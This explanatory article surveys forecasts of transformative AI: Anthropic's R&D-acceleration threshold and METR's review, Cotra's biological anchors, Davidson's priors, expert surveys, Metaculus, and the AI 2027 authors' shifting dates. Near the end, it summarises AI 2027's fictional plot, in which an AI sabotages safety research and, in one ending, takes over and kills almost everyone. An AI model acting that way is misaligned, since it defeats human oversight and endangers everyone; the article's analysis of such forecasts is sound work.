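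The company's statements changed quickly over 2026. In April it said that AI's contribution was "well short" of a sustained doubling. Its public risk report in August described the speed-up from AI as significant but still less than twofold. According to Brinsa, the private version was less definite. It gave a central estimate of just under twofold and described more than twofold as plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 times from one of the leading indicators in that version.

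METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models was low as of 15 July. But METR thinks it plausible that the models had crossed the threshold by then.

In early November, Anthropic said in its stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it amended the filing to say it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. The policy allows this, so the statement does not confirm that AI had already doubled the pace.

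Faster AI development leaves less time for oversight. If the July models crossed the threshold, as METR says they may have, Anthropic took almost four months to say so publicly. At twice the earlier pace, its models would have improved as much in that time as they previously did in nearly eight months.

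## Why did estimates based on the brain and on evolution point to about 2050?

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, wrote the most developed forecast of transformative AI up to that time. Cotra used the human brain and evolution to estimate how much computation it would take to train such an AI, then worked out when somebody could afford that much. The median date was about 2050. In the post releasing the forecast, *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), Cotra warned that many of the numbers were still in flux.

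Cotra told Filan (2021) in *Forecasting Transformative AI* that Open Philanthropy mainly wanted to know whether transformative AI had a chance in the tens of percent of arriving within 10 to 20 years. If so, it made sense to fund work with existing AI researchers, while slower projects, such as work with high-school students, would look relatively better if transformative AI was at least 30 years off. Cotra counted AI as transformative if it made the world economy grow ten times as fast, doubling every two and a half years instead of every 25.

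### How much the brain computes

Earlier forecasters who compared computers with the brain mostly asked when a computer as powerful as a brain would become cheap. Cotra added the cost of finding the right program to run on it, which in machine learning is the cost of training.

The estimate still started from the brain, which has about 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections between neurons. Each synapse passes on a signal about once a second. If each signal counts as one to ten arithmetic operations, the brain performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second. Cotra's colleague Joe Carlsmith gave a range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. Neurons might also compute inside their cell bodies, but there are about a thousand times fewer neurons than synapses, so this would change the total much only if each neuron's internal work took over a thousand times as many operations as a synapse's.

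Cotra then assumed that a transformative model would need ten times as much computation as the brain, or 10¹⁶ operations a second. A model that can't do everything a person can might need less than the brain does, but engineers' creations are often less efficient than nature's. Cameras, for example, are bulkier than eyes and cost more to make.

This adjustment is weaker than it looks. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422* (2026) relays reader David Schneider-Joseph's point that most comparisons like the one between dialysis machines and kidneys would have given nearly the same answer 20 years earlier or later, so they provide little evidence of how good AI methods were in 2020.

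### From one lifetime to all of evolution

Nobody knew how much training a model of that size would need, so Cotra used six estimates, or anchors. The medians below come from Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* (2022). The weights are those in Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* (2022), a long review by the blogger Scott Alexander. (Epoch's summary swaps the weights for the short and long horizons.)

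| Anchor | What it assumes training must match | Operations needed with 2020 methods | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One person's learning from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | A brain-sized network with feedback every 1 to 1,000 seconds | 10³² | 20% |
| Genome | A network with as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | A brain-sized network with feedback every 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
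| Long horizon | A brain-sized network with feedback every 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁷ | 15% |
| Evolution | All the computation in animals' nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these | More than any of the anchors | | 10% |

The lifetime anchor starts from the computation a brain performs while a person grows up, which is about 10²⁴ operations, assuming 10¹⁵ a second for about 10⁹ seconds. Cotra raised this to 10²⁸, partly because engineered systems are inefficient, and still gave it little weight because models had always needed longer than people to learn a task. The unadjusted figure has already proved too low, since Google's language model PaLM took 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations to train in 2022 and did not transform the economy.

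For the three brain-sized networks, Cotra relied on scaling laws, which are regularities in how much data larger models need. A model that performs 10¹⁶ operations a second would have about 10¹⁵ parameters, or weights, and training it would take about

10³⁰ × H operations

where H is the "effective horizon length" in seconds. This is how long the model must act before anyone can tell whether it did well, so it differs from METR's time horizon. A model that predicts the next word gets feedback almost at once. One that plays StarCraft waits about ten minutes to learn whether it won, and one that runs a company might wait years. The middle of the medium range is about 30,000 seconds, or eight hours, which gives 3 × 10³⁴ operations.

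The genome anchor is based on the idea that evolution searched through compact genomes that grow into brains, rather than through all possible brains. Researchers might do the same with a small program. The human genome holds about 750 million bytes, far fewer than the number of parameters in a brain-sized network. But each attempt might need years of feedback, which brings the total computation back up to 10³³ operations. Cotra gave this anchor a weight of only 10% because developers did not build models that way.

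Cotra also lowered her estimate of the chance that training would be very cheap, because if $1 million had been enough in 2020, somebody would probably have done it already.

### Evolution as a rough upper bound

Cotra's figure for evolution comes from multiplying about 10¹⁶ seconds of animal life by 10²⁰ animals alive at any one time and 10⁵ operations per second per animal. The last number is about right for a nematode, a tiny worm. Nematodes are so numerous that larger animals hardly affect the total.

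Evolution produced the human brain through trial and error. Researchers with enough computing power for 10⁴¹ operations could in principle copy that search without understanding how minds work, and anything they did understand would reduce the computation needed. They could skip most of what evolution did, such as producing animals outside the human lineage. They can also improve a network deliberately instead of waiting for useful mutations.

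The bound is rough because the total covers only the computation inside nervous systems, and simulating evolution would also require simulating the animals' environment. Intelligence may also have evolved here by luck. People could only find themselves on a planet where intelligence did evolve, so its evolution here doesn't show how often such a search succeeds. Cotra's 10% for "none of these" allows for both problems.

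### One path to a date

To turn an amount of computation into a year, Cotra projected three trends. In 2020 a dollar bought about 10¹⁷ operations, and Cotra expected that price to halve every 2.5 years. The largest training budget would reach $1 billion in 2025 and then double every two years, up to a limit of 1% of the largest country's GDP. Every two to three years, better algorithms would halve the computation needed.

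The medium horizon needs 3 × 10³⁴ operations, which would have cost $300 quadrillion at 2020 prices. The table shows the three trends, assuming that better algorithms halve the number of operations needed every 2.5 years and that spending is limited to $400 billion, or 1% of a $40 trillion economy.

| | 2025 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations per dollar | 4 × 10¹⁷ | 6 × 10¹⁸ | 10²⁰ |
| Largest training budget | $1 billion | $32 billion | $400 billion |
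| Gain from algorithms since 2020 | 4 times | 64 times | 1,000 times |
| Effective compute (the product of the three) | 1.6 × 10²⁷ | 1.3 × 10³¹ | 4 × 10³⁴ |

On this path, a company could afford to train the model shortly before 2045. Cotra's overall median was later, at 2052 before rounding, because the full calculation includes the more expensive anchors and limits how far algorithms can improve. The full calculation gave a 10% chance by 2031 and 78% by 2100.

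The path also shows why such different anchors could give similar dates. Effective compute grows tenfold about every two and a half years until spending reaches its limit. The lifetime estimate becomes affordable in 2027, and the medium-horizon estimate, which is three million times as large, becomes affordable only about 17 years later.

Cotra expected computation to become at most a million times cheaper, at which point $400 billion would buy 4 × 10³⁴ operations. To reach the evolution-based estimate of 10⁴¹ operations, algorithms would also have to become 2.5 million times more efficient. So even if 10⁴¹ is a sound upper bound on the computation needed, it doesn't usefully limit how late transformative AI could arrive.

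### A forecast from past failures alone

Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, took almost the opposite approach in a 2021 report on "semi-informative priors". He set aside what AI systems could do and asked what a reasonable person would expect if they knew only when AI research began, how much effort had gone into it, and that it had not yet succeeded.

The method generalises Laplace's rule of succession, a formula for the chance that something will happen when it has failed to happen so far. If each year of research counts as one attempt, then

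chance of success next year = 1 / (n + 1/p)

where n is the number of failed years and p is the chance of success in the first. Laplace's own rule sets p at one half, which is far too hopeful for the first year of a new science. Suppose instead that p was 1 in 300 when the field began in 1956. After 64 failed years, the chance for the next year is 1 in 364. The chance of success by 2100 is 18%, and it doesn't reach 50% until 2383. Even with p at one half, the median would be 2085.

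Davidson tried many versions, some of which counted researchers' working years or computation instead of calendar years. According to Epoch AI, the combined forecast gave a 6% chance by 2030, 11% by 2050 and 20% by 2100, which puts the median after 2100.

Cotra's and Davidson's dates differ so much because their methods treat progress differently. In Cotra's model, more computation brings developers closer to a target, and Cotra assumes a 90% chance that one of the anchors is high enough. In the simple version of Davidson's model, a year in which AI learns to write working programs counts as a failure, just like a year with no progress. That leaves a lot of probability for futures in which AI still needs breakthroughs nobody has thought of.

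Davidson's method is a sensible guard against overconfidence when nobody can tell how close a goal is, but it becomes less useful as better evidence comes in. When Epoch's staff compared five models, they gave Cotra's about half of the total weight and Davidson's a little over a quarter.

### Do biological quantities constrain AI?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, thought Cotra's whole approach was mistaken. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), he points out that a brain runs on about 20 watts, yet nobody would predict that AGI will arrive in the year computers can draw 20 watts, because people can see that computers and brains use energy in completely different ways. He argues that they probably use computation just as differently, and that comparing their computation seems reasonable only because nobody knows the details.

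The robotics researcher Hans Moravec had already made a forecast of this kind in 1988. He estimated that the brain performs 10¹³ operations a second and expected supercomputers to match it, and strong AI to arrive, around 2010. Supercomputers reached that speed in 2008 without producing strong AI. Cotra would answer that Moravec left out the computation needed for training. Yudkowsky thinks that including it still leaves a larger mistake, because the computation AI needs depends on how much researchers know about building it, and that can't be worked out from biology.

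This view also implies that such estimates will usually be too high. Basing an estimate on a rerun of evolution means assuming that researchers will learn nothing, and basing it on training a brain-sized network with 2020 methods means assuming that they will find nothing fundamentally better in 30 years. Yudkowsky expected AGI well before 2050, probably by a route that Cotra's model did not include.

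In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021), Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy answered that computation is more relevant than electricity to forecasting AI. AI had steadily improved as developers used more computation, and it had begun to manage tasks such as vision as computers came within a few orders of magnitude of the brain's computing power. He would have been interested in a forecast based on watts if the same had been true of them. Karnofsky also doubted that a new approach would replace neural networks by 2040, since they had produced most of the previous decade's breakthroughs.

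Experiments with chess programs suggest that both hardware and algorithms mattered. The AI researcher Paul Christiano estimated that modern algorithms would have won the 1995 computer championship with about a fiftieth of the computation, while modern hardware would have cut the cost of winning more than a thousandfold. Hardware therefore mattered far more for reaching the 1995 standard. But the old programs could not have reached the 2015 standard on any realistic amount of hardware, so better algorithms were essential for that.

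In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky makes a more modest case for the method. If training one enormous network would work by some date, AI should arrive by about then, and a cleverer route would only bring it forward. Karnofsky defends the method well and accepts much of Yudkowsky's point about direction. But his argument doesn't support 2050 as a median, because a median should be as likely to be too late as too early.

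### Which inputs were wrong

Transformative AI has not arrived, so nobody can yet judge the accuracy of the forecast date. The forecast's inputs are easier to check, and Alexander did so in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026). The review draws on a 2025 report by John Crox, who compared Epoch's data with the assumptions in Cotra's model and in a related 2023 model by Davidson. The figure Cotra and Davidson assumed for physical compute follows from their other two figures.

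| Growth per year | Cotra and Davidson | Epoch's figures |
|---|---|---|
| Physical compute in the largest training runs | about 2.8 times | 3.6 times |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 1.3 times | 3.0 times |
| Effective compute | 3.6 times | 10.7 times |

Physical compute depends on spending, chip prices and the length of training runs. Cotra came close on spending and chip prices, and so correctly expected the enormous data centres of the following years, but left out the length of training runs, which companies increased.

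The serious error was assuming that algorithms would improve by 30% a year, when they improved by about 200%. Over five years, effective compute would increase about 600 times at the forecast rate of 3.6-fold a year, but about 140,000 times at the observed rate of 10.7-fold.

Cotra had relied mainly on one study of image recognition. It found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, a program from 2012, fell 44-fold in seven years, halving every 16 months. Cotra assumed a slower halving time of two or three years because researchers could tune their methods directly to an image test, whereas no such test existed for transformative AI. This adjustment made the error worse, but even the study's rate of progress, about 70% a year, was far too low. Later research found much faster progress on hard tasks than on easy ones, and matching AlexNet had become easy. Cotra had acknowledged spending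 less time on algorithms than on any other main part of the model.

If algorithms become three times as efficient each year in the worked path above and nothing else changes, the date moves from 2045 to 2032. Crox got 2030 by putting all of Epoch's figures into Davidson's 2023 model, which also accounts for AI speeding up its own development. Both results depend on rapid gains continuing. For the 2032 date, algorithms would have to be about 500,000 times as efficient by then as they were in 2020.

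The strange anchors distorted the estimate less. Alexander found that dropping every anchor except the one based on a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days hardly changes the result, because the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out.

A proper sensitivity test might have exposed the model's weak point. When Alexander changed several inputs at once in 2022, the median moved only from 2052 to about 2065. The forecast looked robust because faster algorithms offset lower spending and slower falls in price. Marius Hobbhahn of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research also pointed out that year that Cotra had used single values for the rates of progress in chips and algorithms. This left out much of the uncertainty about those rates and made the forecast overconfident.

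Forecasts have moved in the direction Yudkowsky expected, but not yet for his main reason. AI has advanced mostly through larger neural networks and better ways of training them, which Alexander counts in Cotra's favour.

### Cotra's later dates

Cotra moved to earlier dates long before that review. In 2020 the model gave about a 15% chance of transformative AI by 2036. *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (Cotra, 2022) raised this to 35% and moved the median earlier, to about 2040.

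The main reason was that Cotra now thought it would be enough for AI to automate most of AI research, rather than nearly all the work of scientists, because the resulting systems could soon automate the rest. Such an AI might also need less training. Programming gives quick feedback, and there is plenty of code to learn from, so a short horizon seemed more plausible than before.

Cotra also found that a dollar bought nearly ten times as much computation in 2020 as the model had assumed. Correcting this mistake makes the date in the worked path above a little over three years earlier. Deep learning had also kept improving with scale when it might have stalled. But large models turned out to need more data than Cotra had assumed, which suggested a later date.

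In *AI Timelines*, a November 2023 dialogue, Cotra gave a median of 13 years, or about 2036, for AI able to do 99% of the jobs that people could then do entirely remotely. Cotra has since given a median of 2031 or 2032 for a milestone well short of the 2020 definition of transformative AI. The original model gave a roughly 10% chance that anyone could afford to train a transformative model by then.

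## How have the dates given by researchers and forecasting crowds moved?

Cotra and Davidson calculated their dates, but most other forecasts of human-level AI come from asking people directly. Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts has asked AI researchers nearly the same questions since 2016.

### The AI Impacts surveys

Grace writes to researchers who have recently published at leading AI venues. In 2016 and 2022 the venues were NeurIPS and ICML, two machine learning conferences. In 2023 Grace added four more and contacted about 20,000 people. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods, the invitation mentions only "the future of AI progress", and respondents are paid. Both the wording and the payment help to reach researchers who have no strong views on the subject.

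The main question is when "high-level machine intelligence" will be feasible. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) defines this as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents are to leave out tasks where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury. They are also to consider feasibility rather than adoption, and to assume that science continues without major disruption.

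Other respondents get a question about the "full automation of labor", when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. The table gives the dates by which respondents as a group saw a 50% chance of each:

| Survey | Respondents | Response rate | All tasks | All occupations | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| June–August 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
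| October 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

The forecast date for machines being able to do every task moved one year earlier between 2016 and 2022, then another 13 years earlier in little more than a year. The 2023 respondents also gave a 10% chance of this happening by 2027.

Each of these dates is the year in which the average of the researchers' probability curves passes 50%. Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability, and Grace and colleagues fit a smooth curve to them before averaging all the curves. This is different from taking the median of the researchers' own median dates. The average includes researchers who expect AI soon and researchers who expect it in a century, so few people may hold the view it describes.

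Grace ran a fourth survey in 2024 and wrote in October 2025 that the results were coming soon. They were still unpublished in March 2026, so the creator of a Manifold betting question that depends on them, *The probability of "extremely bad outcomes e.g., human extinction" from AGI* (2024), extended its deadline. The newest published answers at that time were therefore from October 2023, almost a year before the first reasoning models.

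### All tasks or all occupations

In all three surveys, the date given for when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people was more than 60 years later than the date for every task. The two dates should be nearly the same, because jobs are made up of tasks, and machines that can do every task can also do every job.

Grace and colleagues don't know why respondents give later dates for occupations than for tasks. One difference is that only the question about tasks includes an instruction to assume that science continues without disruption. The question about occupations also comes after several others. Respondents first give dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then name a job they expect to be among the last that machines could do. Someone who has just thought of a job that is especially hard to automate will probably give a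 later date for all jobs. Convergence Analysis' *Timelines to Transformative AI* suggests that the word "automation" may also make people think of machines actually replacing workers, despite the instruction to consider only feasibility.

Alexander gives a more general explanation in *Through a Glass Darkly*. Many respondents work on things like computer vision or robot arms and may never have thought about human-level AI in these terms. People without a settled opinion make one up when asked, and small changes in wording then have large effects.

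The forecasts also depended on how the question was asked. Half the respondents estimated how likely machines were to be able to do every task by certain years, and the other half gave the years by which that would reach certain probabilities. In 2023 the first group put a 50% chance 34 years away, or about 2057, while the second put it 17 years away, or about 2040.

A newspaper could therefore have taken 2040, 2047, 2057 or 2116 from the same survey and reported it as the date by which experts expect AI to match people. A government would have 17 years to prepare if it planned around 2040, and almost a century if it planned around 2116.

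AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends summarising forecasts with more than one year. It combines answers about tasks and occupations and reports that the median expert thinks full automation is 20% likely by 2048 and 80% likely by 2103. A quarter of the experts put the chance by 2048 at 1% or less. These figures summarise researchers' beliefs better than "2047" alone, although they still average answers to two questions that people seem to understand differently.

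The change between surveys is more reliable than the dates themselves, because the wording stayed the same. Between 2022 and 2023, the wait for all tasks fell from 38 years to 24 and the wait for all occupations fell from 142 years to 93, both drops of more than a third. The two answer formats gave waits for all tasks that differed by more than the 14-year drop, but even the longer of the two 2023 figures, 34 years, was shorter than the 38 years from the combined 2022 survey.

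Grace and colleagues also asked researchers how much of the progress needed to reach human level in their own area had happened since they began working in it. If ten years covered a third of the distance, the rest would take another 20 years at the same speed. The median answer implied 19 more years. That is much closer to the 24 years respondents gave for all tasks than to the 93 they gave for all occupations, which is some reason to take the earlier date more seriously. However, a researcher's own area may be easier to automate than most human work.

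### The Metaculus crowd

Metaculus pools its users' forecasts, giving more weight to people with good records. Both of its questions on general AI require a system that can pass a Turing test and explain its choices to the judges. As Alexander describes them, the easier question also requires the system to pass the SAT (an American university entrance exam), interpret ambiguous sentences and play video games. The harder one requires it to give expert-level answers on any subject, succeed in programming interviews and assemble a Lego set.

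Even the harder question requires less than "every task", so its forecast date should be earlier than the one in the AI Impacts survey. But the question could resolve late for reasons that matter little to society. A company could build an AI that does most office work without teaching it to assemble Lego, and it has no obvious commercial reason to make its chatbot pass for a person during two hours of hostile questioning.

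The median for AGI on Metaculus moved as follows:

| Date of forecast | Median for AGI | Time remaining |
|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | 2041 | 18 years |
| February 2024 | 2031 | 7 years |
| October 2025 | October 2033 | 8 years |
| December 2026 | April 2030 | 3 years and 4 months |

The largest drop came in the year after February 2023. ChatGPT had launched shortly before, and OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. Convergence Analysis thinks rapid advances such as ChatGPT almost certainly explain why the surveyed experts gave earlier dates at around the same time, and the same is probably true of the Metaculus users.

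The median then moved later by about two years between February 2024 and October 2025. The 20 months that passed without AGI could by themselves account for most of this change, so it doesn't necessarily mean that AI progress disappointed forecasters.

By December 2026 the median had moved earlier by three and a half years. During those 14 months Anthropic released Opus 4.6, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and METR published its estimate that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed. The two readings are too far apart to show which of these mattered most.

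### Superforecasters and expert panels

Forecasters with proven records have tended to give later dates than AI specialists. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on threats to humanity with 89 superforecasters and 80 specialists. To avoid arguments over the definition of AGI, it asked for the chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would believe AGI existed by a given year. The median answers, as Convergence Analysis reports them, were:

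| Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 1% | 21% | 75% |
| AI experts | 9% | 46% | 87% |
| Experts on other threats to humanity | 10% | 48% | 90% |

The superforecasters' record is mostly on questions that resolve within a few years, so it is weak evidence of how well they can forecast decades ahead. They have also done poorly on recent AI questions. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that they underestimated the last 18 months of progress even more than AI experts did.

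The same institute now regularly surveys a panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers and strong forecasters. LEAP's *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* (2026) covers the survey of April and May 2026, which defined AGI as a system that outperforms the top 10% of experts at 90% of non-physical work, for no more than five times what a person would cost. The panel's median date for AGI was 2050, according to Lee's *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* ("Will the AGI 2027 prediction be scored?") (2026).

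People who seek out AI forecasting give much earlier dates. In a public survey behind AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, participants' median date for AI that is better than people at every cognitive task was 2030. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026) that they expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, though this milestone covers only AI research.

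### What individual researchers expect

Some well-known researchers also changed their forecasts in 2023, the same year as the survey respondents. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, expected human-level AI in 5 to 20 years with 90% confidence, having previously thought it would take "decades to centuries". Hinton said that general-purpose AI might be 20 years away or less, after earlier giving a range of 20 to 50 years. Both gave broad ranges and did not say exactly what a system would have to do, so their statements are better evidence that their forecasts shortened than of a particular date.

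The inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted in 1999 that human-level AI would arrive in 2029, and confirmed that date in March 2024. His forecast was once far earlier than most, but is now close to the Metaculus median because other people's forecasts have moved earlier. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, thought in 2023 that AGI could be four or five years away, which would mean 2027 or 2028.

Other researchers doubt that a date is worth giving. Yudkowsky advises against naming one, although he said in 2023 that AGI could take three years or 15 and that he did not really expect it to take 50. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig had concluded by then that AGI was already here, so they had no date to forecast. A date also isn't much use without a definition. Lee points out that the investor Nathan Benaich predicts "AGI 2027" in his *State of AI Report 2026* but never says what would count as AGI, so nobody will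 be able to score the prediction fairly.

Convergence Analysis notes that several prominent sceptics argue against early dates but often don't give their own. Any list of researchers' dates therefore leaves out many of the people who expect AGI late or never, so its average is too early.

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) is based on interviews with 25 leading researchers from companies and universities in August and September 2025. The researchers disagreed about timelines, and the academics were more sceptical than company staff that AI could set off explosive growth. Company staff have better evidence because they see unreleased models, but they also have a financial and career interest in rapid progress. The interviews can't show which of these explains the difference in views. Despite their disagreements, 20 of the 25 considered the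 automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

### Why the dates moved

The main group forecasts, in order, are:

| When | Who answered | What they dated | 50% date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–13 | Experts polled by Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* | AI that can do most professions as well as a typical person | 2040–2050 |
| 2016 | AI Impacts respondents | Every task, better and more cheaply than people | 2061 |
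| 2018 | Experts surveyed by Gruetzemacher and colleagues | 99% of paid tasks, as well as people | 2068 |
| 2019 | Experts surveyed by Zhang and colleagues | 90% of economically relevant tasks, as well as people | 2060 |
| 2022 | AI Impacts respondents | Every task, better and more cheaply than people | 2060 |
| 2022 | Superforecasters | Bostrom believes that AGI exists | Between 2050 and 2100 |
| February 2023 | Metaculus users | Metaculus's definition of AGI | 2041 |
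| October 2023 | AI Impacts respondents | Every task, better and more cheaply than people | 2047 |
| February 2024 | Metaculus users | Metaculus's definition of AGI | 2031 |
| October 2025 | Metaculus users | The harder Metaculus question | October 2033 |
| April–May 2026 | The Forecasting Research Institute's panel | Better than the top 10% of experts at 90% of non-physical work | 2050 |
| December 2026 | Metaculus users | The harder Metaculus question | April 2030 |

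Most of the swings in the table come from changes in the question or in who answered it. The table seems to show experts becoming more pessimistic after 2013, less pessimistic in 2023 and more pessimistic again in 2026.

Definitions explain part of the jump from 2040–2050 to 2061. Müller and Bostrom used "high-level machine intelligence" to mean AI that could do most professions, while AI Impacts used it to mean AI that could do every task, which is much harder. The shared name still causes mistakes, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, quotes the easier definition when it describes the AI Impacts results. Definitions can't explain every difference between surveys, because Gruetzemacher's and Zhang's respondents gave later dates than the 2023 AI Impacts group for slightly easier milestones.

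A change in who answers can move a median even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose five forecasters give 2028, 2030, 2035, 2050 and 2070, so their median is 2035. If the two most sceptical stop answering, the median becomes 2030. This could easily happen on Metaculus, where people choose which questions to answer. It could also explain much of the difference between the Metaculus median and the expert panel's date of 2050.

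The AI Impacts surveys have the same problem in principle, because only about 6% of the 2022 respondents had also answered in 2016. However, respondents from the four venues that Grace added in 2023 had similar opinions to those from the original two. Grace also found that researchers who took their first degree in Asia were less likely to respond. They tend to expect human-level AI sooner, so a representative sample would probably have given a slightly earlier date. Only about 10% of respondents said they were particularly interested in the social effects of very advanced AI, which limits how far enthusiasts or worriers could have shifted the result.

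The 13-year move between 2022 and 2023 is the best evidence that researchers changed their minds, because the definition stayed the same, the respondents were similar, and the difference is too large to be chance. Over that year, the evidence about AI changed, as did the attention it was getting. Forecasts for 32 specific tasks moved only one year earlier on average, but respondents expected AI to do most of these tasks within about a decade, so the dates had less room to move.

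### Do forecasters follow one another?

When several groups move earlier together, it is tempting to count each as separate confirmation. That would be right only if they made their mistakes independently. If ten equally good forecasts have errors with a correlation of 0.5, averaging them is only as informative as averaging

10 / (1 + 9 × 0.5) ≈ 1.8

independent forecasts.

There are good reasons to expect such a correlation. Forecasters all saw ChatGPT at the same time, and most now rely on the same few benchmarks and trend lines. They can also see each other's answers. AI Impacts links to its past surveys in its invitations, and Metaculus shows its current median to every visitor. Convergence Analysis warns of information cascades, in which people adopt a view because others hold it and so make it look better supported than it is.

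Forecasters may also be following a convention. Platt's Law, named after the writer Charles Platt, is the observation that forecasts of transformative AI are always about 30 years away when they are made. A 30-year forecast sounds hopeful but not reckless, and the forecaster will probably have retired before anyone can check it. Between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, people answering purely by convention would have moved their dates six years later, while people who had a fixed date in mind and learned nothing new wouldn't have moved them at all. Alexander found that the median move for specific milestones was three years, halfway between these two cases.

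The AI Impacts respondents put human-level AI 45 years away in 2016, 38 in 2022 and 24 in 2023, and Metaculus users now put AGI just over three years away. These forecasts have not followed Platt's Law, the observation that forecasters always put human-level AI about 30 years away. Forecasters have not simply copied each other either, since the expert panel and the Metaculus users were still about 20 years apart in 2026.

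The most recent forecasts are the clearest example of forecasters relying on the same evidence. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues moved their dates earlier, largely because of METR's estimate of how much AI had sped up research at Anthropic. METR's report also influenced other forecasters, so if METR overestimated the speed-up, all of these forecasts are too early for the same reason.

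## Why did the authors of AI 2027 move their dates later and then earlier?

Lifland's group, the nonprofit AI Futures Project, moved its dates later during 2025, mostly because it corrected its own forecasting model. It moved them earlier during 2026, mostly because of evidence that AI was improving at coding, and speeding up AI research, faster than the group had expected.

### The scenario

The group is best known for *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a story that describes month by month how AI might become superhuman. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, had worked at OpenAI. Eli Lifland summarised the plot in a podcast episode, AXRP's *50* (2026).

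In AI 2027, a fictional American company called OpenBrain has almost automated coding by early 2027, and China steals its model. AI then takes over the research, and within about a year it is much better than the best people at every cognitive task. Staff notice signs that the AI is sabotaging safety research, and a committee of company and government officials votes on whether to slow down. In one ending, the race goes on, and by 2030 AI runs nearly everything and kills almost everyone with a biological weapon. In the other, a slowdown of a few months is just enough to make the American AI safe. The authors tried to write a good ending with a longer slowdown, but could not make the politics believable.

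US Vice President JD Vance read the scenario, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). In July 2026 the group followed it with a proposal to delay superintelligence until 2040.

Kokotajlo's median forecast was 2027 when the group began writing in 2024, but it had moved to 2028 by publication. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explains that the group kept 2027 in the title because it was still Kokotajlo's most likely single year, and because changing it would have been annoying. The other authors had later medians, so Alexander suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning there was only about a 20% chance that AI would develop faster.

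The group forecasts several milestones, which are easy to confuse:

| Milestone | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Automated Coder | A leading lab would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | A lab would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human team without AI |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | AI is at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
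| Superintelligence | AI is much better than the best people at virtually all cognitive tasks |

When the group gives a date for AGI, it means TED-AI.

### Two forecasters

The AI Futures Project has published a history of Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians for AGI. Kokotajlo's main changes were:

| When | Median | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | about 2070 | |
| Early 2020 | about 2050 | None |
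| November 2020 | 2030 | None |
| August 2021 | 2029 | None |
| December 2022 | 2027 | None, but Kokotajlo had just joined OpenAI |
| February 2025 | 2028 | An argument by Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic that large gaps would remain after AI mastered the benchmarks |
| November 2025 | 2030 | Progress somewhat slower than in the scenario |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | Results of the group's new model |

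The group estimated the first two median dates from probabilities Kokotajlo had given earlier. In 2018 he gave a 30% chance of human-level AI by 2040, and in early 2020 he gave a 40% chance. The November 2020 forecast was for a "point of no return", which could come before AGI. Part of the 20-year drop during 2020 may therefore be due to forecasting a different event.

Lifland started later and was more cautious:

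| When | Median | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2060 | Agreed roughly with Karnofsky, and suspected that people drawn to AI safety lean towards early dates |
| July 2022 | 2050 | Had badly underestimated progress on two benchmarks |
| January 2024 | 2038 | Probably GPT-4, and Cotra's earlier dates |
| Mid-2024 | 2035 | Partly spending time with people who expected AGI sooner |
| December 2024 | 2032 | Early results from the group's first model, and high scores on a test of AI research |
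| April 2025 | 2031 | The finished version of that model |
| July 2025 | 2033 | Corrections to the model, and evidence that AI could slow programmers down |
| January 2026 | January 2035 | Results of the new model |

The two forecasts were more than 20 years apart at the end of 2022 but only three years apart by April 2025. They converged partly because of evidence and partly because forecasters influence one another. Lifland's explanation for the mid-2024 change is unusually frank about that influence.

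### What the newspapers compared

In January 2026 the Guardian reported that Kokotajlo had "rolled back his timeline for AI doom", in a story that also ran in the Irish Examiner as *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*. TechCentral.ie reported that the group now expected AI to code autonomously in the early 2030s instead of 2027, and superintelligence in 2034.

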